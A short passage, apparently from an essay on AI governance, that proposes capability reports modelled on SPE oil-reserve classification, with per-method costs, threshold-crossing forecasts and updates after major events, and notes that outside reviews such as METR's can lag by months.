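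Oil prices can also change quickly, and SPE already moves quantities between classes when price forecasts change. A capability report could do the same if it gave each method's cost and a forecast of when it would cross the relevant limit. It would also need updates after major events, such as a new scaffold, a large price cut or the release of the weights. Even outside reviews can lag. METR's review of Anthropic's models from July 15 appeared on November 5, almost four months later.
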